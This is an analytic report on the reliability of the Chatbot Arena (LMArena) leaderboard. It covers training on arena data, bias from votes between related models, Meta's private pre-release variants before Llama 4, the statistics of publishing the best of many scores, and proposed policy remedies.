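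Past prompts are useful to developers because visitors repeat some of them. Of the single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word among those sent in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A developer that had collected the December prompts could have prepared its models for some of the January ones, although more than 90% had no close match.

LMArena discloses in its *privacy policy* that third-party AI providers may access and use personal information that visitors share. Singh and colleagues consider it likely that providers use arena data to improve their scores, but offer no direct evidence that any particular provider trained on it.

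### The fine-tuning experiment

To estimate how useful such data might be, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They trained three versions for the same number of steps and varied only the share of examples from arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

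The versions answered prompts from ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the arena's operators had selected from visitors' submissions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each version's answer was better than that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The versions were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
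|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain reported in the audit's abstract. If human voters had produced the same results, the model would have risen from about 205 rating points below Llama to level with it. Most of the improvement came with the first 30%.

LMArena objected that the result does not support a claim about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had justified the test by its 98.6% correlation with the arena's rankings. That correlation is useful evidence for ordinary models, but it might not hold for models trained specifically on arena data. Such training could raise a model's scores from GPT-4o more than its votes from people. LMArena is therefore right that the 112% should not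 be read as a gain in arena votes. The experiment still makes some gain on the live site plausible, because the training data and the test prompts both came from the arena's visitors.

It is less clear how much of an advantage the largest providers had. The experiment compares having arena data with having none, but every lab could get some. At 1,300 steps of 128 examples each, the 70% mixture used about 116,000 arena examples. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced a public release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and LMArena (2025) counts 1.5 million visitor prompts released for open research. A small lab could therefore assemble a training set of similar size, though with older prompts. Singh and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative because some large providers may have five to ten times as much data as the experiment used. But raising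 the share of arena data from 30% to 70% brought a much smaller gain than raising it from 0% to 30%, so the benefit would probably not grow in proportion to the amount of data.

Besides learning what visitors ask, the model may have improved partly by imitating answers from stronger models, if the arena samples included them. A provider would not get those answers from its own API traffic.

The flat MMLU scores show that the training did not add general knowledge. Singh and colleagues read the contrast as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on this particular test but not in general. But a multiple-choice exam is a weak check on that, because it would also miss real improvements in how clearly or helpfully a model writes. Testing open-ended answers to prompts from another source would have been more informative.

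If training on arena prompts raises a model's rating, no reweighting of votes can remove the effect, because voters prefer the new answers and the rating correctly measures that preference on the arena's own prompts. Readers are mistaken when they take the rating as a measure of how well the model will do on other people's questions.

### Current rules on sampling and data

Arena's rules on showing top models more often have become less explicit since September 2025 (see the previous section), and Arena does not say how large its adjustments are. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an outside study that uses the site's older votes, notes that the platform changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models.

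Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles are between two public models, so private variants may take part in up to 80%. Each battle can include only one private variant, so these variants could receive up to 40% of all the requests the site sends to models. Even if Arena treats public models equally, a company with ten models on the site gets about ten times the traffic of a company with one.

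The rules on sharing data have also changed. Under its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena gave the provider of an unreleased model that model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. It also offered early access to data, on request, to any provider that wanted to improve its models. It promised that from July 1, 2025, it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names.

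Arena's current policy has no 20% limit and no promise to publish every vote. The company shares conversation data with the providers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models" and periodically releases portions of its data to the public. It says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data. Outsiders can check the method with only a fraction of the votes, but they can't reproduce the exact ratings or count every model's battles.

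Since March 2026 the site has also turned 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly sampled models. According to the May 12 entry in LMArena's changelog, these votes now count toward the ratings, and the larger volume narrows the confidence intervals. The operators noticed that a model had an advantage in these battles if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Without a correction, companies whose models are popular in direct chat would have gained rating points from that popularity. The operators therefore added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit that estimates this advantage and removes it from the ratings.

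## Votes between near-copies of one model

Companies often have several versions or sizes of one model on the arena at the same time. Meta's Llama 3, for example, came in sizes of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger one should win 60.3% of their direct battles, excluding ties. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds that it won 64.7% of 7,797 such battles, and chance would move that share by only about one percentage point either way. The direct battles put the larger model about 105 rating points ahead, while the battles with other models put it about 73 points ahead.

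The Bradley-Terry model allows only one gap between two models, so the fitted gap falls somewhere between these two figures. Where it falls depends partly on the number of direct battles.

### Measuring how decisive votes are

The study adds a multiplier, k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A\ \text{beats}\ B)}{P(B\ \text{beats}\ A)} = k\,(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. If k is above 1 for some kind of pair, votes on those pairs are more one-sided than the ratings imply. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

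The researchers used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they labeled every pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 non-tied votes, and fitted the strengths and multipliers together to the remaining 1.14 million votes.

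| Relation | Pairs | k | 95% interval | Slope of direct on indirect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.28 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.23 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (by definition) | – | 0.99 |

The last column comes from a simpler check that doesn't use k. For each pair with at least three opponents in common, the researchers compared the log-odds in direct battles with the log-odds implied by battles against those opponents. If Bradley-Terry held, the slope relating the two would be 1, and for unrelated models it almost is. For related models, the direct results are more lopsided than the indirect ones, and the size of this difference ranks the degrees of relatedness in the same order as the multipliers do.

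The first interval is wide because there are only 17 version pairs, from 12 model families. The result doesn't depend on any single family, though, since leaving out any one of them gives a k between 1.34 and 1.43.

### Why near-copies are easier to tell apart

The economist Gérard Debreu described the same problem in 1960 with two recordings of one piece of music. Someone choosing between a recording and something quite different decides largely by taste. When the choice is between two recordings of the same piece, taste in music no longer matters, so a small difference in quality can decide it.

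The study also describes this effect in terms of random noise, treating a voter's liking for an answer as the model's strength plus noise with variance σ². If the noise for two models has correlation ρ (rho), the difference between the two likings has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). For example, a visitor who dislikes long bulleted answers will mark down both versions of a model that writes them, so the dislike cancels out when they meet. With less noise, the same gap in strength produces more one-sided votes. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, k is roughly 1/√(1 − ρ), and a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

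Measurements of the answers partly support this explanation. In votes from 2025, pairs of models with more similarly worded answers had more decisive votes, and the family labels added little once the researchers accounted for wording. In votes from summer 2024, the labels still helped after the researchers accounted for wording and formatting. The votes also can't show whether each visitor focuses on the details that differ or whether visitors have different tastes that affect related models alike.

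### Ties, prompts, topics and timing

Several other things could make votes between related models look unusually decisive, so the researchers repeated the analysis in different ways.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
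| Separate strengths for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The treatment of ties makes the biggest difference. Visitors called a tie in 44% of battles between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The remaining votes between near-copies are more one-sided, but the arena counts a tie as half a win, which pulls the results between related models back towards even. Under that rule the multipliers shrink to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, so the departure from Bradley-Terry on the actual leaderboard is smaller than in the main figures.

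The kind of prompt matters less. The multipliers stay above 1 for English prompts, code prompts and non-code prompts. To test topics, the researchers sorted the prompts in the 2025 votes into 20 clusters and allowed each model a different strength in each cluster. The multipliers rose from 1.24 to 1.46 for versions, from 1.15 to 1.20 for sizes and from 1.17 to 1.24 for other models from one lab. They should have fallen if related models only looked decisive because they were good and bad at the same subjects. Twenty topics are a coarse division, so differences within a topic could still play a part.

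The arena shows a new model heavily after its launch, often against its predecessor, and visitors that month might differ from those who voted on the model's other battles. Comparing models only within the same week hardly changes the result, and dropping each model's first four weeks increases the version effect. Unrelated models launched within 14 days of each other have a k of 0.99, so a shared launch period doesn't by itself make votes decisive.

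### The test on later votes

The 2025 votes come from a later public release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. In that release, the multipliers are 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for other models from one lab. Together they differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004), but each is uncertain individually. With the main analysis's 50-vote minimum, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37.

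The researchers also estimated the multipliers from the 2024 votes and used them unchanged to predict battles between related models in the 2025 release. It is unclear whether this improved the predicted odds, and the multipliers tended to make them slightly too extreme. The evidence that near-copies receive more decisive votes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier, and an operator could not safely apply 1.37 to every new pair of versions.

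MultiPref, a separate set of human ratings, compares every pair of models about equally often, which avoids one weakness of the arena's data. Its estimates of k are 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from one lab, but each comes from only one or two pairs of models, and both intervals include 1.

### How direct battles can reverse an order

Suppose a company replaces model A1 with a new version, A2, which beats A1 in 60% of battles. A1 wins 52% of its battles against an outside model, B, while A2 wins 50%. This could happen if the update fixed small faults that visitors notice when the two versions are side by side, but made the answers slightly less appealing next to B's.

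| | 1,000 battles for each pair | Only 50 battles between A1 and A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A2's wins over A1 | 600 | 30 |
| A2's wins over B | 500 | 500 |
| A2's total wins | 1,100 | 530 |
| A1's wins over A2 | 400 | 20 |
| A1's wins over B | 520 | 520 |
| A1's total wins | 920 | 540 |
| Order in the unweighted fit | A2, B, A1 | A1, A2, B |

With equal numbers of battles, the unweighted fit puts A2 about 42 points above A1. With only 50 direct battles between A1 and A2, it puts A1 about 6 points above A2, and B falls from second place to last, even though voters' preferences are the same in both cases. A1 and A2 tie when there are 100 direct battles for every 1,000 that each version has against B. At that ratio, A2's extra wins over A1 offset its 20 fewer wins over B.

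In the unweighted fit, whichever of A1 and A2 has more total wins gets the higher rating, because both have the same number of battles against B and against each other. As the first section explained, a model's predicted wins in this fit must equal its actual wins. If A1 has the higher rating, the fit predicts more wins for it than for A2, both against B and in their direct battles, so A1 must also have more actual wins.

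More votes don't correct the ranking if the proportions stay the same. With 50,000 battles between A1 and A2 and a million for each of the other pairs, A1 still leads by about 6 points, with a margin of error of less than one point, even though it loses 60% of its direct battles with A2.

### Why frequently drawn pairs count for more

Pairs with more votes have more influence on the ratings when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, as explained in the first section. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* states the general result that different sampling policies can lead to different rankings, "even with arbitrarily large samples", unless the fit adjusts for uneven sampling.

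This doesn't require a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, give an example with five players, each of whom usually beats everyone below. The schedule has only four pairings:

- Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games.
- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70%.
- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

The fit rates players 4 and 5 almost equally, so winning 99% of games against player 5 raises a player's rating far more than winning 70% against player 4. The fit puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2, although player 2 would win 60% of their direct games. After 10,000 simulated games, the two players' confidence intervals are far apart. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair met equally often, the fit would rank players by their average win rates, which gives the right order in this example.

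The arena's data met both conditions for such an effect. In about 1.5 million battles between 129 models, Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.001). They also found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two models in a battle, so strong models tended to meet each other. But the departure from Bradley-Terry seems small, because a more flexible system that gives each model several numbers instead of one predicted the votes no better.

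The simulation in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* shows how much the choice of pairing policy can matter. It uses ten models and 10,000 battles per trial, with an automated scoring model in place of voters. Under every policy, 10% of battles use a pair drawn uniformly at random. For each policy, the table shows how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true difference between two models, using the worst result among the 45 pairs.

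| How the other 90% of pairs are drawn | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Only among the five top-rated models | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly between models with close ratings | 50% | 87% |
| Triple weight for models in the top 30% | 72% | 88% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 formula | 88% | 88% |

The 2024 formula needs little correction because it spreads votes almost evenly across pairs. The third policy simplifies the arena's 2025 practice of showing top models more often. Without reweighting, this policy can miss the true difference 28% of the time.

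### How far real ratings move

On the real leaderboard, near-copies have had little effect on the order. When *Similar Models, Broken Odds* corrected for the extra decisiveness, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8. No two related models changed places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which limited the influence of the rest.

The absence of swaps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the correction assumes that the same model is better both in direct battles and against outsiders. It makes the gap between two related models count for more, but it cannot describe a pair like A1 and A2, where one model wins the direct battles and the other does better against outsiders. If near-copies differed from other pairs only in k, the better version would win more often against every opponent, and changing the number of direct battles could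 not reverse their order as long as both had the same schedule.

Extra decisiveness alone can still move a model past an outsider. Suppose A2 is 50 points stronger than A1, B is 5 points stronger than A2, and k is 1.37 between A1 and A2. If A1 and A2 never meet, the fit puts B 5 points above A2. If all three pairs meet equally often, A2's one-sided wins over A1 put A2 about 1 point above B. This 6-point shift is about as large as the largest ones on the real leaderboard, and could matter at the top of a table where the first two models are 7 points apart.

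Direct battles are much more useful than the leaderboard to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the 2024 fit, about 260 direct votes are enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. A direct vote between two versions carries about 1.9 times (1.37 squared) as much information about the gap between them as a vote against an equally strong unrelated model.

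### Equal weight for every pair is also a choice

Reweighting the votes corrects the reversed order in the example. If each of the 50 votes between A1 and A2 counts 20 times as much as each other vote, all three pairs have equal weight, and the fit puts A2 first, B second and A1 third. But 50 direct votes are so few that chance would still put A1 above A2 in about one such experiment in ten.

Even if every pair has equal weight and voters' preferences stay the same, the ratings depend on which models are on the list. Suppose B's developer adds ten exact copies of B, making eleven in all. A2's win rate is 20 points higher than A1's when the two face each other, but 2 points lower than A1's against each copy of B. Across the eleven copies, that adds up to a 22-point disadvantage, so A1 now ranks above A2.

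Adding weak versions can also raise the rating of a company's best model. With a single A1 in the pool, the equally weighted fit puts A2 about 28 points above B. With ten copies of A1, the lead grows to about 70 points, even though A2 and B split their direct battles evenly. A2 benefits because it beats A1 more often than B does. Ten more opponents would have a much smaller effect on a table with hundreds of models, but a company with many models on the site still has more influence over the average opponent.

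Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, compare ranking by average win rate to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival placed lower on a ballot. Adding near-duplicates of one candidate can change who wins a Borda election. Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted Bradley-Terry fit in which an option counts for less if it closely resembles others. Their method is meant for training chatbots on human preferences, but they note that an option could also be a whole model.

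Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, go further and require "clone invariance", which means that adding an exact copy of a model leaves all existing ratings unchanged. Elo ratings and simple averages lack this property. Their method treats evaluation as a game and derives the ratings from an equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by switching strategy. Unlike a gap in Arena ratings, a gap between two of these ratings does not translate into a win probability, which is a drawback for a public leaderboard.

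Prompts can be duplicated as well as models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts that were unfavorable to one Gemini model. The Elo ratings became more skewed as copies were added, while equilibrium ratings changed much less. The votes came from a language model that may favor the Gemini family, so the effect of duplication is more informative than the ranking.

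Giving less weight to similar models also requires deciding which models are similar, and names and release notes don't always settle this. Of the 129 models in the 2024 votes, 13 had family labels that were judgment calls. These 13 included search-enabled variants, unreleased models under code names, and models listed under names that a company had assigned to different models over time.

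## Meta's 27 private variants before Llama 4

Before releasing a model, companies also put near-copies of it on the arena as private variants under code names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 variants from Meta on the main arena and 16 more on the arena for questions about images. They also found ten from Google, seven from Amazon, and one each from xAI and Reka. In one place they date all 27 Meta variants to March, but their records show two of them, frost and anonymous-engine-2, in battles in February.

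The variants appeared in many of the site's battles. On March 12, the audit's script recorded 152 battles between pairs of models, and three of the variants (goose, deep-inertia and consolidation) filled 59 of the 304 places.

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April, and one of them, Maverick, quickly reached second place on the leaderboard. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users did not find Maverick better than models ranked below it. One likely reason is that the version rated in the arena, which was "optimized for conversationality", differed slightly from the one users could get.

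LMArena responded in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customized to appeal to human voters. It added that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the statement on April 8. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and promised to rate the version available on Hugging Face, a site for downloading open models.

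The second-place model therefore differed from the one Meta had released. A company that tests many variants and publishes only its best score will also tend to publish one that is too high. Singh and colleagues could not measure how much this helped Maverick because they had no access to the variants' scores. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version of their paper, they describe an unnamed provider that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position", but they do not show which code name, if any, belonged to the listed model.

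### How the audit identified the variants

In the audit, Singh and colleagues used a script to ask models "Who are you?", sometimes adding an instruction to give only a name and who trained the model. They assigned each variant to the company named in its replies. The variant called kronus named Meta in 73 replies, typically answering "Llama, trained by Meta."

The evidence that the variants were Meta's is strong for 20 of the 27, which each gave at least eight replies mentioning Meta or its Llama models. It is thin for the other seven, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, which gave only one to four such replies each, 18 in all. The recorded replies from these seven models are almost identical, so the models probably have a common origin.

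A model's reply can also name the wrong company. If another company trains Llama further, the resulting model's replies may still identify it as Llama. Nvidia's march-chatbot-r, for example, was described in its own reply as built on Llama from Meta, and only the mention of Nvidia showed who had submitted it. LMArena was testing routers, which pass each prompt to another model, and their replies identified them as ChatGPT or a Google model. Singh and colleagues recognized the routers by their code names.

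The count of 27 could equally be too low. Fourteen private models never gave a maker in their replies, including anonymous-engine-1, while 12 replies from anonymous-engine-2 named Llama. The script's small daily sample could also have missed variants that appeared rarely.

LMArena did not contest the count of 27 in its written reply, and the news report quotes LMArena's operators confirming that they helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4. The exact number is uncertain, but Meta very likely tested more than a handful.

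### The testing policy of March 2024

LMArena denies that there was a secret policy. LMSYS (2024) had published rules for unreleased models on March 1, 2024. The version updated that May has four steps:

1. The operators add the model under an anonymous label.
2. They keep it on the site until its rating is stable or the provider withdraws it.
3. They send the provider the rating privately, along with up to 20% of the votes.
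4. They remove the model.

The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, so a variant's score stays private unless the company releases that variant. If the company released a variant during the test, the operators immediately switched to the procedure for public models, but votes from the private phase still counted. According to LMArena, a model tested before release went on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing". A new model's first published rating could therefore be based entirely on votes that the company had used to choose it.

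Singh and colleagues call the practice undisclosed, which is true of its scale. The public rules in 2024 allowed a provider to withdraw a model and keep its score private, but they did not cover testing many variants in parallel. LMArena added a sentence allowing this in its mid-2025 policy, after the audit appeared.

Private testing itself was routine. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. The company says in its introduction to the site that the code names help developers "experiment and learn about what to release publicly".

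The two sides also disagree about who had access. LMArena says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It counts nine pre-release models from Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs such as xAI or OpenAI tested. Singh and colleagues found no pre-release models from academic labs and infer that only some providers knew they could submit them. The inference is plausible but indirect, because university groups may have had no unreleased models to test. Cohere's four variants on the main arena were part of the audit's experiments.

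### Why the best of many scores is too high

LMArena said its policy stops providers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objects that this misses the main point, which is that a company can test dozens of variants and then release the one with the highest score.

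If two identical copies of a model each receive 3,000 votes, the formula in the first section gives each score a standard error of about 6.3 points. The two scores will differ by an average of 7.2 points by chance, so the higher one will be an average of 3.6 points above the true rating. A company that publishes the higher score gains those 3.6 points without improving the model.

The gain grows with the number of copies. Let F(x) be the probability that one copy's score is below x. If the errors are independent, the probability that all N scores are below x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times. Singh and colleagues use this to show that the best score exceeds a single score on average by

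$$E[\text{best of } N] - E[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - F(x)^N\big)\,dx$$

For any N above 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the integral is positive unless the score has no random error.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average excess is a fixed multiple of the standard error. The table shows this excess for identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The last column gives the chance that the best score's 95% interval contains the true rating.

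| Identical variants | Average excess in standard errors | Average excess in points | Interval contains the true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 28% |

If all 27 variants were identical, the published interval would miss the true rating about half the time, almost always by being too high. The usual interval accounts for chance error in one score, but not for the 26 scores that the company discarded.

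Singh and colleagues estimate that the best of 50 identical variants would score 17.7 points too high on average. They multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for numbers this small. When N is 50, it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25, and using 2.25 lowers the estimate to about 14 points. LMArena's analysis gives about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties may explain the remaining difference. If 35% of battles end in a tie, as they did between unrelated models in the arena's 2023–2024 votes, the standard error falls to about 5.1 points and the average excess to 11.5.

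When both sides assume identical variants, they nearly agree on the size of the effect. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* calls the differences between 50 identical submissions negligible. That is fair when comparing models 100 points apart, but an 11-point excess is larger than the seven-point gap between the top two models in November 2026.

Publishing only the highest-rated variant creates bias even if every variant's votes are representative, because the company chooses which one to publish after seeing the fitted ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* instead treats this selection as a breach of the unbiased-sampling assumption.

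### When the variants really differ

The variants a company tests differ in their training, so some are better than others, and choosing the one with the highest score partly selects for quality.

Suppose the variants' true ratings and the chance errors in their scores follow normal distributions with standard deviations τ and σ. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.00 of these standard deviations above the mean. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead comes from a higher true rating, and the rest comes from chance error.

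With a true spread of 10 points and an error of 6.3, the measured spread is 11.8 points. The winner's score is then about 24 points above the average variant's true rating, of which about 17 points are real and about 7 are luck. The table repeats the calculation for other spreads, again with 27 variants and 3,000 votes each.

| True spread of the variants | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real part | Overrating |
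|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ in quality, the more the company gains from testing them and the less the winner is overrated, because luck is less likely to decide which variant comes first.

LMArena argues that any non-trivial boost must come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best one. The table supports the first claim for large boosts but not for small ones, which can be mostly or entirely luck. "Better" here means only that the arena's voters prefer the variant's answers. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well there, so the winner may be the variant that best suits those tastes.

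Luck in the scores can put a weaker model first. Suppose company B tests a single model, and company A tests 27 variants that are on average 20 points weaker than B's, with a spread of 10 points in their true ratings. On average, A's best-scoring variant would appear about 4 points ahead of B's model but actually be about 3 points behind it, a difference of about 7 points due to luck.

Fewer votes make the overrating worse. With 1,000 votes for each variant, the standard error is 11 points. If the variants' true ratings had a spread of 10 points, the winner would really be about 13 points better than average and would be overrated by about 16.

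### The audit's simulations

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and plotted the best score against the number of variants tested. The second version of their paper gives two incompatible figures for the gain. It is about 100 points for 10 variants in a box at the start of the chapter, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. An appendix repeats the second figure, so the first is probably left over from an earlier draft.

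These figures require families of models whose measured ratings vary by very different amounts. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a spread of about 65.

LMArena objected that the first version's simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley-Terry model, and that the outcome depended entirely on the curve width the researchers chose. In the second version, Singh and colleagues describe generating artificial battles and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to them, which addresses the first objection. The second objection still applies, because they assume the spread of the variants rather than measuring it.

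They also mislabel part of the gain by calling all of it selection bias, which they say persists even with unlimited votes when the variants truly differ. With unlimited votes there is no chance error, so the winner leads because voters prefer it. For their example of 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points, they give a bias of about 56 points. Under a normal distribution, the lead would be about 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are overrating.

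The real 43 points can still be unfair to competitors. A company that tests one model gets an average variant from its own range, while a company that tests 50 gets close to the best of its range. In the audit's second simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several variants and choose among them.

### Two tests with Aya Vision

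In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried the strategy on the live site with Cohere's Aya Vision models, which answer questions about images. They submitted two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model without telling the operators that they were identical. They also submitted two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, both strong final candidates according to Cohere's internal tests. They submitted only two models at a time to limit the demand on volunteers.

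| Models | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different versions, 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores differ by no more than the expected noise. (It quoted slightly different scores, 1069 and 1054.) It is right on this narrow point. Judging by the widths of the intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart in about 27% of such tests, so the gap is not evidence that the arena rated the copies incorrectly.

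The overlap does not rebut the criticism, though, because selecting the higher score exploits this noise. Cohere could have published the 1069 score and withdrawn the 1052, which would have placed the listed model above four others by luck alone. With errors of this size, publishing the higher of two scores for identical models gains about 6 points on average. The earlier table shows that submitting two copies is a very mild form of the strategy.

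The gap between the 32B versions is harder to attribute to chance. Two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more in only about 3% of tests. The versions' intervals overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test of a difference because both errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once. Taken at face value, the pair suggests a true spread of about 24 points, close to the roughly 26 that the audit's 50-point simulation implies. But a single pair is very weak evidence for the size of a spread, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends", which suggests that other readings may have been closer together.

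### What fresh votes, caps and disclosure would fix

LMArena argued that the bias "quickly goes to zero" because new votes keep arriving. Votes cast after the company has chosen a variant aren't affected by that selection, so they move the rating closer to its true value. If a model has 2,000 selected votes, another 2,000 fresh votes cut the bias by about half, but reducing it to a tenth takes 18,000. A high rank is also probably worth the most to the company at launch, before the new votes have corrected it.

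Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the bias immediately. The rating would be less precise at first, with a margin of about ±15 points from 2,000 fresh votes, compared with ±11 from 4,000, but the model can collect another 2,000. This remedy works only if the company cannot withdraw the model once fresh voting has started. Otherwise, it could use the new score to decide whether to keep the model.

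Singh and colleagues propose a cap on private variants, for example three at a time per provider. Elsewhere they propose a cap for each model launch, which is stricter because a company limited to three at a time could still test 27 variants in nine rounds. They would apply the limit to the provider as a whole, since outsiders can't check which variants belong to which model.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also recommends that the operators publish every variant's score permanently. Willison wants each top model to have a footnote giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

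The table compares the proposals for a company with 27 variants, a true spread of 10 points and 2,000 pre-release votes for each variant.

| Rule | Winner's real lead over the average variant | Overrating |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the best score as it stands | 16 | 9.5 |
| Add 2,000 fresh votes | 16 | 4.8 |
| Use only fresh votes | 16 | 0 |
| Allow three variants, publish the best | 7 | 4.0 |
| Publish all 27 scores | 16 | 9.5, but readers can estimate it |

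A cap reduces the overrating but doesn't remove it. It also reduces the real lead, the advantage that small labs object to, and limits how many of the visitors' prompts one company can collect. But it makes it harder for companies to find the variant that people like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

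Disclosure lets readers correct the rating, though it doesn't change the rating itself. In this example, readers would see that the 27 scores have a spread of about 12.7 points, while chance alone would produce 7.8, and could calculate that about 38% of the winner's lead is probably luck. A company might dislike publishing the scores of models it has abandoned, and some might stop testing on the site as a result.

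None of these rules would have prevented the confusion over Maverick, where the listed model differed from the released one. To prevent that, the operators would have to check that the two models are the same.

### From "provisional" to "preliminary"

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to label a new score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 further votes. A company could have tested 10 variants without getting the label and still gained most of the benefit of testing 27. At 2,000 votes each, the best of 10 identical variants is overrated by about 12 points, compared with 15.5 for the best of 27.

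The mid-2025 policy did not include the promised label. LMArena added it under a different name in its policy of September 8, 2025, which marked the score of any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model had "enough fresh votes" after its public release. The new rule is broader than the promise, because it applies even to a company that tested one variant, but it is also vaguer, because it requires "enough" votes instead of 2,000.

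Arena kept this rule in its policy of April 30, 2026, and in the later, undated version. In neither version does it explain whether pre-release votes are dropped from the calculation once enough fresh votes arrive. If they are kept, the number of fresh votes required determines how much of the bias remains when the label is removed. For a model with the minimum of 1,000 votes before release, 1,000 fresh votes would halve the bias and 9,000 would cut it to a tenth.

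Under the 2026 rules, a provider can no longer stop the testing of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score when testing ends. The provider can still withdraw a private variant at any time.

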